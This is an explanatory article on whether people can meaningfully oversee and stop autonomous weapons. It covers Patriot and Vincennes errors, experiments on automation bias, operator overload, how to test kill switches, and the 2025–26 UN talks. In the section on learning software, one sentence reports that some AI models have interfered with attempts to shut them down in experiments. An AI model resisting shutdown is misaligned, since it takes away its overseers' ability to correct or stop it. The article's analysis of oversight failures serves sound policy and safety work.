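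The board recommended giving operators more control. It also recommended training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to an extract from its full report that Hawley quotes.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, agrees about the training but is more pessimistic about supervision. He had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and warned in 1992 against relying on its automatic mode. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very bad at this. They lose concentration when nothing happens, and they lose their feel for a system they no longer operate themselves, so they need time to catch up when something goes wrong.

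The Army had made this worse by shortening training after the 1991 Gulf War and putting inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing acknowledging that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Crews practised set drills, which they could perform perfectly without learning to recognise a false alarm. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

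Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but in his experience this can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

His doubts are a problem for the board's recommendation, because giving operators more authority without more information or time mostly changes who gets blamed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, so more control would have done little to help them. They needed the missing codes, a connection to headquarters and permission to wait.

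After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is coming. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that the batteries had to stop. Hawley still supports automatic fire against large missile attacks, which would overwhelm human operators, as long as crews learn from difficult cases when not to trust it.

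Later training taught operators to question the system's identifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that operators still moved on before they became experts. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### The USS *Vincennes*, July 1988

In the Patriot cases, people deferred to a computer, but people can also make bad decisions when they don't. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread largely correct information from their computer and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board.

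The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas at 9:47. One team in the ship's command centre was trying to sink the boats, and the crew had 3 minutes and 45 seconds from take-off to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported it descending towards them.

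The first public account repeated the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, claimed the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the civilian air corridor. The official investigation found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe later said the captain never received the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft was not part of the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

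The official investigation blamed the false reports of a descent on "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack unconsciously fitted the evidence to it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) thinks the display was more important. It didn't show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued fiercely for an indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling.

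The third explanation concerns the track numbers that Aegis assigns to aircraft. A later reconstruction suggests that the system automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received correct data about the descending American plane instead of the airliner. If so, the system's measurements were accurate, but it did not alert the crew that the airliner's number had changed.

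These explanations are compatible, because people rely on their expectations when a screen is hard to read. Ding notes that the 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. He is right that better training could not have added a missing indicator, though the investigation also faulted an officer for passing information to the captain without checking it properly.

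Human approval did not prevent the attack by the *Vincennes*. Software that checked the crew's reports might have helped more than another person checking the machine. It could have compared each spoken or typed report of a descent with the recorded altitude and warned the crew that the two conflicted.

Good displays make such contradictions easier to see. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer fourteen rules of thumb, drawn from 120 articles and revised after practitioners tried them on real designs. They recommend showing each reading next to earlier ones, so that people can see which way and how fast it is changing, and making an abnormal event look different from a normal one even before anyone knows what it is. They also warn that people may miss a signal that is on the screen. The rules come from general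 work on people and machines, not from work on weapons, but showing the altitude trend on the *Vincennes* would have followed them.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Accidents give investigators only a few cases, all of which ended badly. Researchers use experiments to find out how often people accept bad advice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest such study in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much. This tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers more trusting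 of AI, but the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

Also in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to an attack decision. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard advice from a robot. The advice was random, but participants still reversed their decisions more than half the time when it contradicted them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

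That result is alarming but hard to apply directly. The images appeared too briefly for anyone to be sure, and it is reasonable for an unsure person to take advice from an adviser they believe is competent. An operator who can watch a vehicle for two minutes has a much better reason to disagree with the software.

Laboratory tasks differ from combat in other ways, which could make performance either better or worse. Participants know that nobody will die, so they may think less carefully than a soldier would. But they aren't exhausted or afraid, no officer is shouting at them, and a wrong veto won't let a missile hit their ship. They also see many errors in a short session. A real supervisor may watch correct identifications for weeks before the first wrong one, and Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that vigilance is worst in these conditions. An experiment can show that a design confuses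 even comfortable, alert people, but a design that does well in an experiment may still fail with a tired operator at the end of a night shift.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

A supervisor with several weapons has to share attention between them. Robotics researchers estimate the largest manageable number with a formula called fan-out:

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

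Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle five:

120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

The operator spends 30 seconds on the first drone and then 30 seconds on each of the other four. By then, 120 seconds have passed since the operator left the first drone, and it needs attention again.

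This leaves the operator busy 100% of the time, which people can't sustain. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel to find a realistic limit. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The results suggested that performance falls noticeably once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

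In the example, each drone takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time. Five drones would take up all of it, so with a limit of 70%, the operator can handle only three.

The larger problem is that fan-out is a reliable guide only if the drones need attention one at a time. If the five drones needed attention at random moments, two or more would need it together about a quarter of the time, even before counting the delays this causes. Overlaps are likely to be more common in an attack, because a swarm that reaches a town will find many possible targets at once, and a shared software fault could make every drone choose a wrong one.

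Suppose all five drones select wrong targets at the same moment and will attack in 60 seconds unless the operator vetoes them. If each veto takes 30 seconds, the operator can stop two drones, and the other three attack. With 30 drones, the operator still stops only two, and 28 attack.

| Drones needing a veto at once | Stopped within 60 seconds | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
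| 30 | 2 | 28 |

When one operator oversees too many weapons, some must wait for attention. A weapon that needs approval for each attack stands still while it waits, as a delivery robot would. This wastes time, but it is safer than supervised autonomy, under which a weapon can attack unless the operator stops it. There, the waiting weapons attack before the operator has checked them, so overloading the operator can kill people.

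Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) corrected the formula by adding waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average, the example becomes 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1, which is three drones. In their simulation of several unmanned aircraft, including waits cut the estimated capacity by up to 67%. Even when the aircraft were so automated that the operator intervened only in exceptional cases, the estimate fell by 36%. The main delay was the time operators took to realise that an aircraft needed them, rather than the queue. Automation that gives operators less to do can therefore make them slower to notice when they need to intervene.

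A single command that stops every drone avoids the queue, because the operator doesn't have to inspect each target first. But it also cancels the correct attacks, and an operator who has noticed only one error may hesitate to stop thirty drones. An army that relies on such a command should tell its operators in advance how many errors justify using it, so that they don't have to work it out during the 60 seconds.

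### Lavender and approval under pressure

People can be overloaded even when each attack needs their approval. The best-known allegation of this concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza from October 2023. Lavender reportedly produced names of suspected militants, but people still had to approve the targets and carry out the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

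The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that early in the war some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. An earlier check of a sample had already found that about 10% of the names were wrong.

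One person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about nine working years. The list was not a count of people attacked, but the difference in time shows how strong the temptation to hurry must have been. If the 10% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

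The length of the check may matter less than its content. Checking for a man's name or voice could reveal that the software had marked a woman, but not that it had marked the wrong man. An officer could have spent ten minutes confirming that the target was male without catching most of the errors.

The Israeli army denied the main claims. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

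Nobody outside the army has published records that would settle this. The officers were anonymous, and the 20-second figure is what some of them remembered, not a measured average. But several described their own work, and their accounts make them look bad. The army's statement about its rules doesn't contradict them, because a rule requiring an examination doesn't determine how long people spend on it when they have dozens of names to approve in a day.

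If the officers' accounts are accurate, Lavender shows that the approval cap does little to restrain an army willing to rush its approvals. A human would have approved every strike, but the army would have learned almost nothing new from those approvals.

### Signs that an override is only formal

Outsiders can rarely watch operators at work, but they can sometimes obtain logs, training manuals or testimony that can show whether an override is more than a formality.

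**Vetoes are almost never used.** To interpret a low number of vetoes, an assessor needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate. If a separate check finds that 10% of the system's proposals are wrong, operators who catch most of the errors should reject nearly 100 in every 1,000. If they reject two, either they are not really checking the proposals or they are looking for the wrong thing.

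**The operator has no independent information.** An assessor should ask what the operator can see that the software has not already used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had an IFF check that could confirm a friendly aircraft, but when no reply came, the crew could not use it to distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile. A supervisor who sees only a box labelled "tank" has even less information. A live picture, a second type of sensor or a call to troops nearby gives the operator a reason to disagree with the software, but a second operator looking at the same box adds no new information.

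An army can check whether operators have enough time to intervene by measuring how long trained people take to find a planted error and comparing that with the time they get in an operation. If they need 40 seconds and the weapon waits only ten, it will attack before they can veto the error. The comparison should use the busiest minute expected, because an average would hide the moments when several weapons need attention at once.

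**Operators are penalized for delay.** Before 2003, the culture in Patriot units rewarded crews for reacting quickly and trusting the system. Firing at a symbol was consistent with their training, but a crew that waited would have had to explain the delay if the missile had been real. The Army did consider reprimanding an officer for failing to abort, but only after a pilot had died. An evaluator can check for this penalty by finding out what happened to the last operator who vetoed a target that turned out to be genuine. If a commander took that operator off the console, the rest of the crew will have learned to approve targets.

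## Testing whether the override works

Logs and testimony can show that an override was useless, but often only after people have died. An army can find this out earlier by testing the override in stages.

| Stage | Evidence | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | A standard that the override can pass or fail | The buyer and the companies bidding |
| Test the parts | Failure rates for the receiver, the timer and the lock on the gun | The manufacturer, and the buyer if the contract demands it |
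| Simulate | How delays add up and what happens when several things fail together | The manufacturer's and the army's engineers |
| Run field trials | Stop times with real crews and real jamming | Military testers, seldom the public |
| Conduct a legal review | A judgement on where, if anywhere, the law allows the weapon's use | Government lawyers and commanders |
| Repeat after each software change | Whether the earlier results still hold | The same people, if anyone repeats the tests |

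### Writing a requirement that a weapon can fail

A testable requirement for the override might be that at least 999 of every 1,000 drones stop attacking within ten seconds of the command, at the longest range and under a stated strength of jamming. "The operator can stop the weapon" is too vague to test, since a drone that obeyed nine commands out of ten would arguably satisfy it.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), advises armed forces to set explicit, testable requirements before they invite bids, because adding safeguards to a finished product is difficult. It calls on governments to publish the error rates they will accept and the tests they will use. The contract should state what the supplier has to prove and who is accountable for failures. The buyer also needs its own experts, or outside evaluators it trusts,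 so that it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's assurances.

The contract also has to define what counts as a failure, and an army that expects jamming needs failures under jamming to count. Suppose a company sends 1,000 stop commands, 100 of them under jamming, and all of them get through except 60 of the jammed ones. If the company excludes the jammed trials because "the link was down", it can report 900 trials without a failure, even though the override failed in 6% of all trials.

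Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish whether governments apply their principles for responsible AI when they buy weapons quickly. Ukrainian units can choose from more than 1,000 products on a state-run online market. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. In November 2025, Britain began a pilot that compares AI models against its defence ministry's benchmarks. The pilot could expose poor targeting software, but a model can pass a benchmark without anyone checking whether a stop command reaches the drone it controls.

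### Using scenarios to find the requirement

An army may not know what to require until it has thought through a particular attack. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published fictional battles for this purpose. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes operations on land, at sea and in the air, most of them in a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta.

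In one scenario, Alpha's troops want to destroy a command post in a cluster of three blocks of flats. Smoke is drifting across the district and civilians are still moving about. Participants choose how to use an autonomous weapon, add their own country's rules and equipment, and discuss what the law requires. They then change conditions such as electronic interference, which can be minimal, intermittent, or strong enough to degrade the targeting links.

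Suppose the participants decide that a person must be able to call off the attack. With minimal interference, an ordinary radio abort command may be enough. When the links degrade, the participants have to choose between a more robust link, a weapon that breaks off its attack when it loses contact, and not using the weapon at all. They can then write their choice into a requirement. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest working backwards in this way to specify override functions, resistance to interference and the precision of area limits.

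Their questions also cover weapons that are supposed to stop themselves. One is whether the weapon keeps checking for people who are wounded or have surrendered, and suspends its attack if it finds them. A weapon that relies on its own recognition software to do this will not stop when the software fails to recognise such a person.

The scenarios contain no legal conclusions and no real weapons, so governments can discuss them without revealing secrets. UNIDIR scheduled four 90-minute workshops for delegates to the expert talks in Geneva between 31 August and 3 September 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. An exercise like this can show that nobody has thought about jamming, but it can't measure how often an override would fail.

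### From the workbench to a tired crew

Engineers can test each part cheaply, for example by sending a receiver thousands of commands while they heat it, freeze it, shake it and drain its battery. But parts that pass these tests can still fail when combined. A receiver may work on a bench but lose the signal in a dive, when the drone's body blocks the antenna.

A simulation can test the parts together and run the same attack thousands of times. Testers can combine a lost link, a position error and a slow operator, which would be expensive to arrange with 200 real drones. However, the simulation includes only the faults its programmers thought of, and an enemy's jamming may differ from the simulated jamming.

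Field trials use real weapons, without live warheads, and their intended crews. Testers switch on a jammer and make one or more drones select a wrong target. They time how long the crew takes to notice and decide, and how long the override command takes to arrive and take effect. If the crew knows a fault is coming, they will look for it, so some trials should contain no fault and others should take place at the end of a dull night shift. The Patriot crews of 2003 could perform their drills perfectly, but this did not prepare them for a false alarm.

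### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an override fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who have seen no failures want to know how high *p* could still be. By convention, they find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. For large *n*, this gives a simple rule:

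95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or one in 1,000 |

A company that demonstrates 30 perfect stops has shown very little. Even 3,000 trials without a failure don't prove that an override fails less than once in 1,000 uses, since one with exactly that failure rate would pass the test about one time in 20. If a single failure occurs, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim equally well.

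At one command a minute, 3,000 trials of a radio link take 50 hours, which is manageable. The testers should spread the trials over many drones, because a badly soldered drone may fail even if a well-made one from the same factory obeys 3,000 times. Self-destruct charges are more expensive to test, since every successful trial destroys a munition.

The crew is the hardest part of the override to test. A crew that has seen the planted fault will expect it next time, so each surprise trial needs new people. If thirty crews all stop the weapon in time, that shows only that crews fail less than about 10% of the time. An army could therefore have almost no evidence that crews will use the override in time, even after thorough tests show that its radios work.

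### Two hundred drones and one command

Even a reliable override often fails somewhere in a large swarm. If each of 200 drones has a 1% chance of ignoring the stop command, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them stop is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If each drone in a swarm of 200 has a 1% chance of failing to obey a stop command, two drones on average will keep operating. If the failure rate is 0.1% and failures are independent, the chance that all 200 stop is 82%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a failure rate of no more than about one in 3,900 commands per drone, and demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 11,700 trials without a failure.

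These figures cover only faults that affect each drone separately, such as a loose wire. The drones also share software, and a fault in it could make all of them ignore the command. If there is a 5% chance that conditions on the day trigger such a fault, the chance that every drone stops falls from 82% to 78%.

A shared fault makes the worst case far worse. If each of the 200 drones has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, three or more would ignore the override command in only about one launch in 900. With the shared fault, all 200 ignore it in one launch out of 20.

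The chance that every drone stops can be misleading by itself. Suppose each of 200 drones has a 1% chance of failing to stop. If the failures are independent, all 200 will stop about 13% of the time. If the failures come entirely from a shared fault, all 200 will stop 99% of the time, but in the remaining 1% none will. An army should therefore ask how many drones could fail together as well as how often they all stop.

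Shared software also weakens the rule of three. Sending the same command to the same software under the same conditions 3,000 times may be closer to one trial than to 3,000. The F-22s' computers shut down when the jets crossed the international date line, a fault that no number of test flights on one side of the line would have revealed. Testers learn more by varying the place, the weather, the jamming and the number of drones in the air than by repeating a test that has already succeeded.

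### Learning software and unfamiliar places

Engineers have decades of experience in testing aircraft and missiles whose parts respond predictably. Software that learns from examples is harder to test, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Goussac and Boulanin explain that engineers judge its reliability mainly through simulations and operational tests, which show only some of the ways it may fail. When it does fail, engineers may be unable to find out why, so they can't be confident they have fixed the cause.

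A simple radio switch that cuts power to a firing circuit doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to keep the stop mechanism separate from the targeting software. Another reason is that, in experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Separation doesn't make the targeting software more predictable, though. If the software makes more mistakes in a new place, operators will have to use the override more often, perhaps for several drones at once.

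Simple mechanisms can also fail in surroundings unlike the test site. The Pentagon tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground without a failure, which by the rule of three implied a failure rate below about one in 22,000. Clearance records from Kuwait implied that at least one in 112 Gator mines became a dud. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because a dud isn't necessarily a live mine.

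### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, although the American directive requires legal reviews of its own.

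Article 36 doesn't mention overrides, so lawyers who are satisfied that people can use a weapon lawfully could approve it even if nobody can stop it. They could also attach conditions. If trials showed that jamming blocked the abort command, they might allow the weapon over open sea but forbid it near towns. Such a condition would be unreliable if the test results were poor. Lawyers who start their review during development can ask for a missing test while engineers can still change the design.

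States have no duty to publish the findings of their weapons reviews, so outsiders seldom learn them. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider reviews critical for keeping unlawful weapons out of use, but warn that few states have much experience with them and that no standard method exists.

Software updates complicate legal review because the treaty doesn't define "new". Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which a weapon's sensors stop recognising enemy tanks because the enemy has put tyres on them. An update could fix this within hours, but it is unclear whether lawyers must then review the weapon again.

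I think they should in this case.

Software that has learned to accept tanks covered in tyres as targets may also accept a farm trailer loaded with tyres. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a commentary from a group of British barristers at Pump Court Chambers, argues that an update can make a system legally a new weapon if it changes how the system selects or engages targets. An update that only corrects a spelling mistake on the operator's screen presumably does not have that effect.

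### Testing again after an update

Like the lawyers' review, the engineers' tests apply only to the version of the software they examined. Three thousand successful trials of last month's software don't establish that the override still works after an update. Knight Capital's runaway trading came partly from a function that nobody had retested after the code around it changed. Similarly, a change to a drone's navigation software could disable its abort command even if nobody changed the abort code.

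An army at war can't spend 50 hours repeating every trial for an update it needs by evening. It could run automated tests on the new version immediately, fly fewer real trials, and install the update on a few drones before the rest. If the stop mechanism has its own receiver and circuit, most of the earlier evidence about it remains valid, and testers can concentrate on whether the new software interferes with it.

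Testing the override becomes harder when the supplier provides AI as a continuing service and can update it at any time. Goussac and Boulanin note that traditional testing assumes a finished product. They suggest that the contract require repeated assessment as the software changes, and that it oblige the supplier to provide the documents needed for a legal review. The contract could also forbid any update that the army has not tested, but soldiers will want an exception if their drones can't recognise tanks and an update would fix that.

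### A score for the override

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for the quality of an override in cyber weapons, software that chooses and attacks computer systems without a person approving each action. The score is 0 if no abort path exists, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Values in between are allowed.

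The scale is simple enough to try on physical weapons. These scores are rough, because they rely on public descriptions and not on tests.

| System | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 1 | The crew is on the same ship and can switch the gun off without a radio link |
| Harop | 0.5 | The operator can call off the dive only while the radio link works |
| Small drone with automatic terminal guidance | 0.5, falling to 0 once jamming cuts the link | The drone continues towards the target its pilot marked |

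The drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia without antennas would score 0 from launch.

Even with a score of 1, the crew may be unable to prevent harm, because the Phalanx's bullets can't be recalled once fired. Nayak and colleagues score the time available to intervene separately, under "time". The scale runs from 0, when an action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can see it, to 1, when people have hours or more to intervene. The Phalanx would score close to 0.

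The scale also doesn't measure what a weapon does when the link fails. An armed ground robot with a radio stop would score 0.5 whether it then halted or kept shooting. An assessor needs to record that default behavior next to the score.

Nayak and colleagues combine the override score with four others, which measure how well the state understands the weapon, how well it can predict the weapon's actions, whether it has time to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards. The override counts for 30% of the total. They searched for a published basis for the weights and found none, so they call the 30% a design choice. A weapon with no abort path could score 0.70 if it got full marks on the other four. That is higher than the score they give any of the eleven real cyber operations they examined, but below their proposed pass mark.

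A weapon that scored 0.6 for its override and 1 for everything else would reach a total of 0.88, just above the pass mark of 0.875 for a target that is probably civilian. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends checking each score separately. The override score is more useful than the total for judging a kill switch.

Nayak and colleagues also score cases more loosely than their definitions allow. They say that NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, had no built-in abort, yet they give it 0.29 for override instead of 0. Three separate runs of a large language model scored the same cases from the written definitions. The runs agreed closely with one another and gave every real operation a lower total than Nayak and colleagues had. Copies of one model are likely to share the same biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between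 three human experts would be.

Finally, the scale gives credit for an abort path even if it is untested, so a switch that nobody has ever pressed could score 1. An assessor should therefore record the number of trials behind each score, the jamming and crews involved, and the software version used.

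## The rules states have set for human control and deactivation

No treaty in force requires every autonomous weapon to have an abort command, a kill switch or even a timer. States have agreed to such requirements only for particular weapons, such as scattered landmines.

In the general law of armed conflict, the closest rule to a deactivation requirement is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. For example, an operator who sees a civilian bus drive onto a targeted bridge must call off the drone if the harm would be excessive and the drone still accepts commands.

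But if a drone sends back no video, nothing becomes apparent to its operator, so an army could seemingly avoid this duty by buying weapons that send back no information. A lawyer could reply that the same article requires armies to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons, so an army that had a controllable drone available should have used it. The article doesn't settle the argument, and many states want rules specifically for autonomous weapons.

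### The December 2025 draft

The most detailed attempt at rules for human control and deactivation is a text that the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems drafted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the version of 18 December 2025, the group provisionally agreed that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. The text lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this, but gives no figures for any of them.

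The deactivation clause allows either timely deactivation by people or a built-in mechanism such as self-destruction, but the experts did not define "timely". The 200 drones in the earlier example would make 60 wrong attacks in six minutes, a delay that might seem timely for a munition that searches for two hours and carries one warhead. A useful definition would have to set the time limit for stopping the weapons according to how fast they attack.

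The draft recommends limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Only the limit on the number of engagements directly caps the harm. The same 200 drones could stay within a 20-minute limit and the boundary of one town and still make 200 wrong attacks.

The experts also wanted states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. For example, a munition sent to find tanks in one valley could choose its own route, but it could not add lorries to its target list or move on to the next valley. It is less clear whether it would be allowed to learn in flight to recognise tanks that the enemy had covered with tyres, because its orders would be the same but it would attack things it would have ignored before.

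### Must people be able to intervene throughout?

The United Nations' group of governmental experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed a sentence allowing people to control a weapon "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects that its use will comply with the law. Ireland wanted people to also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. The machine-generated transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the argument that followed.

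The two versions would apply differently to the munition that hunts radars for two hours without a communications link. Its commander could satisfy the chair's version by determining before launch that the attack would be lawful. Ireland's version would also have required the army to have a way to act if that judgement changed after launch, for example because the radar crew had parked beside a block of flats. This would have come close to a general duty to provide an override.

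Singapore objected that Ireland's wording seemed to require constant human control, and that this would contradict the idea of autonomy. It cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person can't intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that people would not need to control the weapon constantly, but must be able to apply a new judgement to it at any point where the law requires one.

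Norway's reply works well for air defence, because a ship's crew who can switch off an automatic gun have the capacity Ireland described, even though they can't check each shot. The reply works less well for munitions that armies already own and that accept no commands after launch. Ireland's wording could have made some of those munitions hard to use lawfully, which some states would see as a reason to support it and others as a reason to oppose it.

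In March, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Pakistan later gave the clearest explanation of the disagreement, arguing that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. For example, a commander can think carefully before launching a weapon that nobody can stop afterwards.

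Israel objected even to the chair's sentence because it might require a human determination for each use. Israel wanted the text to require a lawful outcome without prescribing how people reach it. The ICRC accepted that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. It regarded the listed measures as a minimum.

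Shortly before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye's delegate said that the text should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control", according to a United Nations transcript. Norway's proposal contained much the same assurance, and the main disagreement was instead over whether people must be able to step in when circumstances change. Türkiye also said that the references to control created no new legal standard, which would leave that question to existing law.

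### What the September report kept

The report the experts adopted on 4 September is weaker than the December draft. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL). Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

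Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had been removed. One of them dealt with manufacturing. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In den Bosch removed the corresponding paragraph on 3 September. According to a second United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

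The limit on the number of engagements had been removed from the chair's text even earlier. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of operation" already covered numbers, but it wanted to give commanders something concrete, such as a number of engagements after which someone has to reauthorise the weapon. When in den Bosch summarised his revised draft on 3 September, he did not mention restoring the limit. Without it, states can still cap the number of attacks, but the text no longer prompts them to.

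The experts may also have dropped the clause on mission parameters. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye cited it as paragraph 36D and interpreted it as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself within parameters a person had authorised. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript, France told a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference that the report lacked limits on a system changing its mission parameters. Either the experts dropped the clause on the evening of the adoption, or France meant more detailed limits.

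The evidence that the deactivation clause made it into the report is also indirect. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended that states retain "the ability to deactivate or neutralize the autonomous weapon system", so the clause was still in the draft then. The organisation's later list of deletions doesn't include it. At the preparatory meeting, In den Bosch also said that the report specified measures for exercising control. The clause therefore probably survived, although Panama complained at the same meeting that some practical guidance on applying human control was missing. Only the report's text, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, can confirm this.

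The report is not binding, so even a clause that stayed in it would not require any state to fit a kill switch. Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations.

### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

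Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By early September there were 70, a majority of the 128 parties. The ICRC cites a different measure of support, the 163 states that backed a resolution in a United Nations General Assembly committee in October calling for the negotiation of an instrument. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can stop negotiations from starting there, however many others support them.

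The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes slightly further than their previous mandate, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations, according to the conference president, objected to "negotiate". The Associated Press gives the word as "elaborate". Neither word commits a state to accepting binding rules in 2028.

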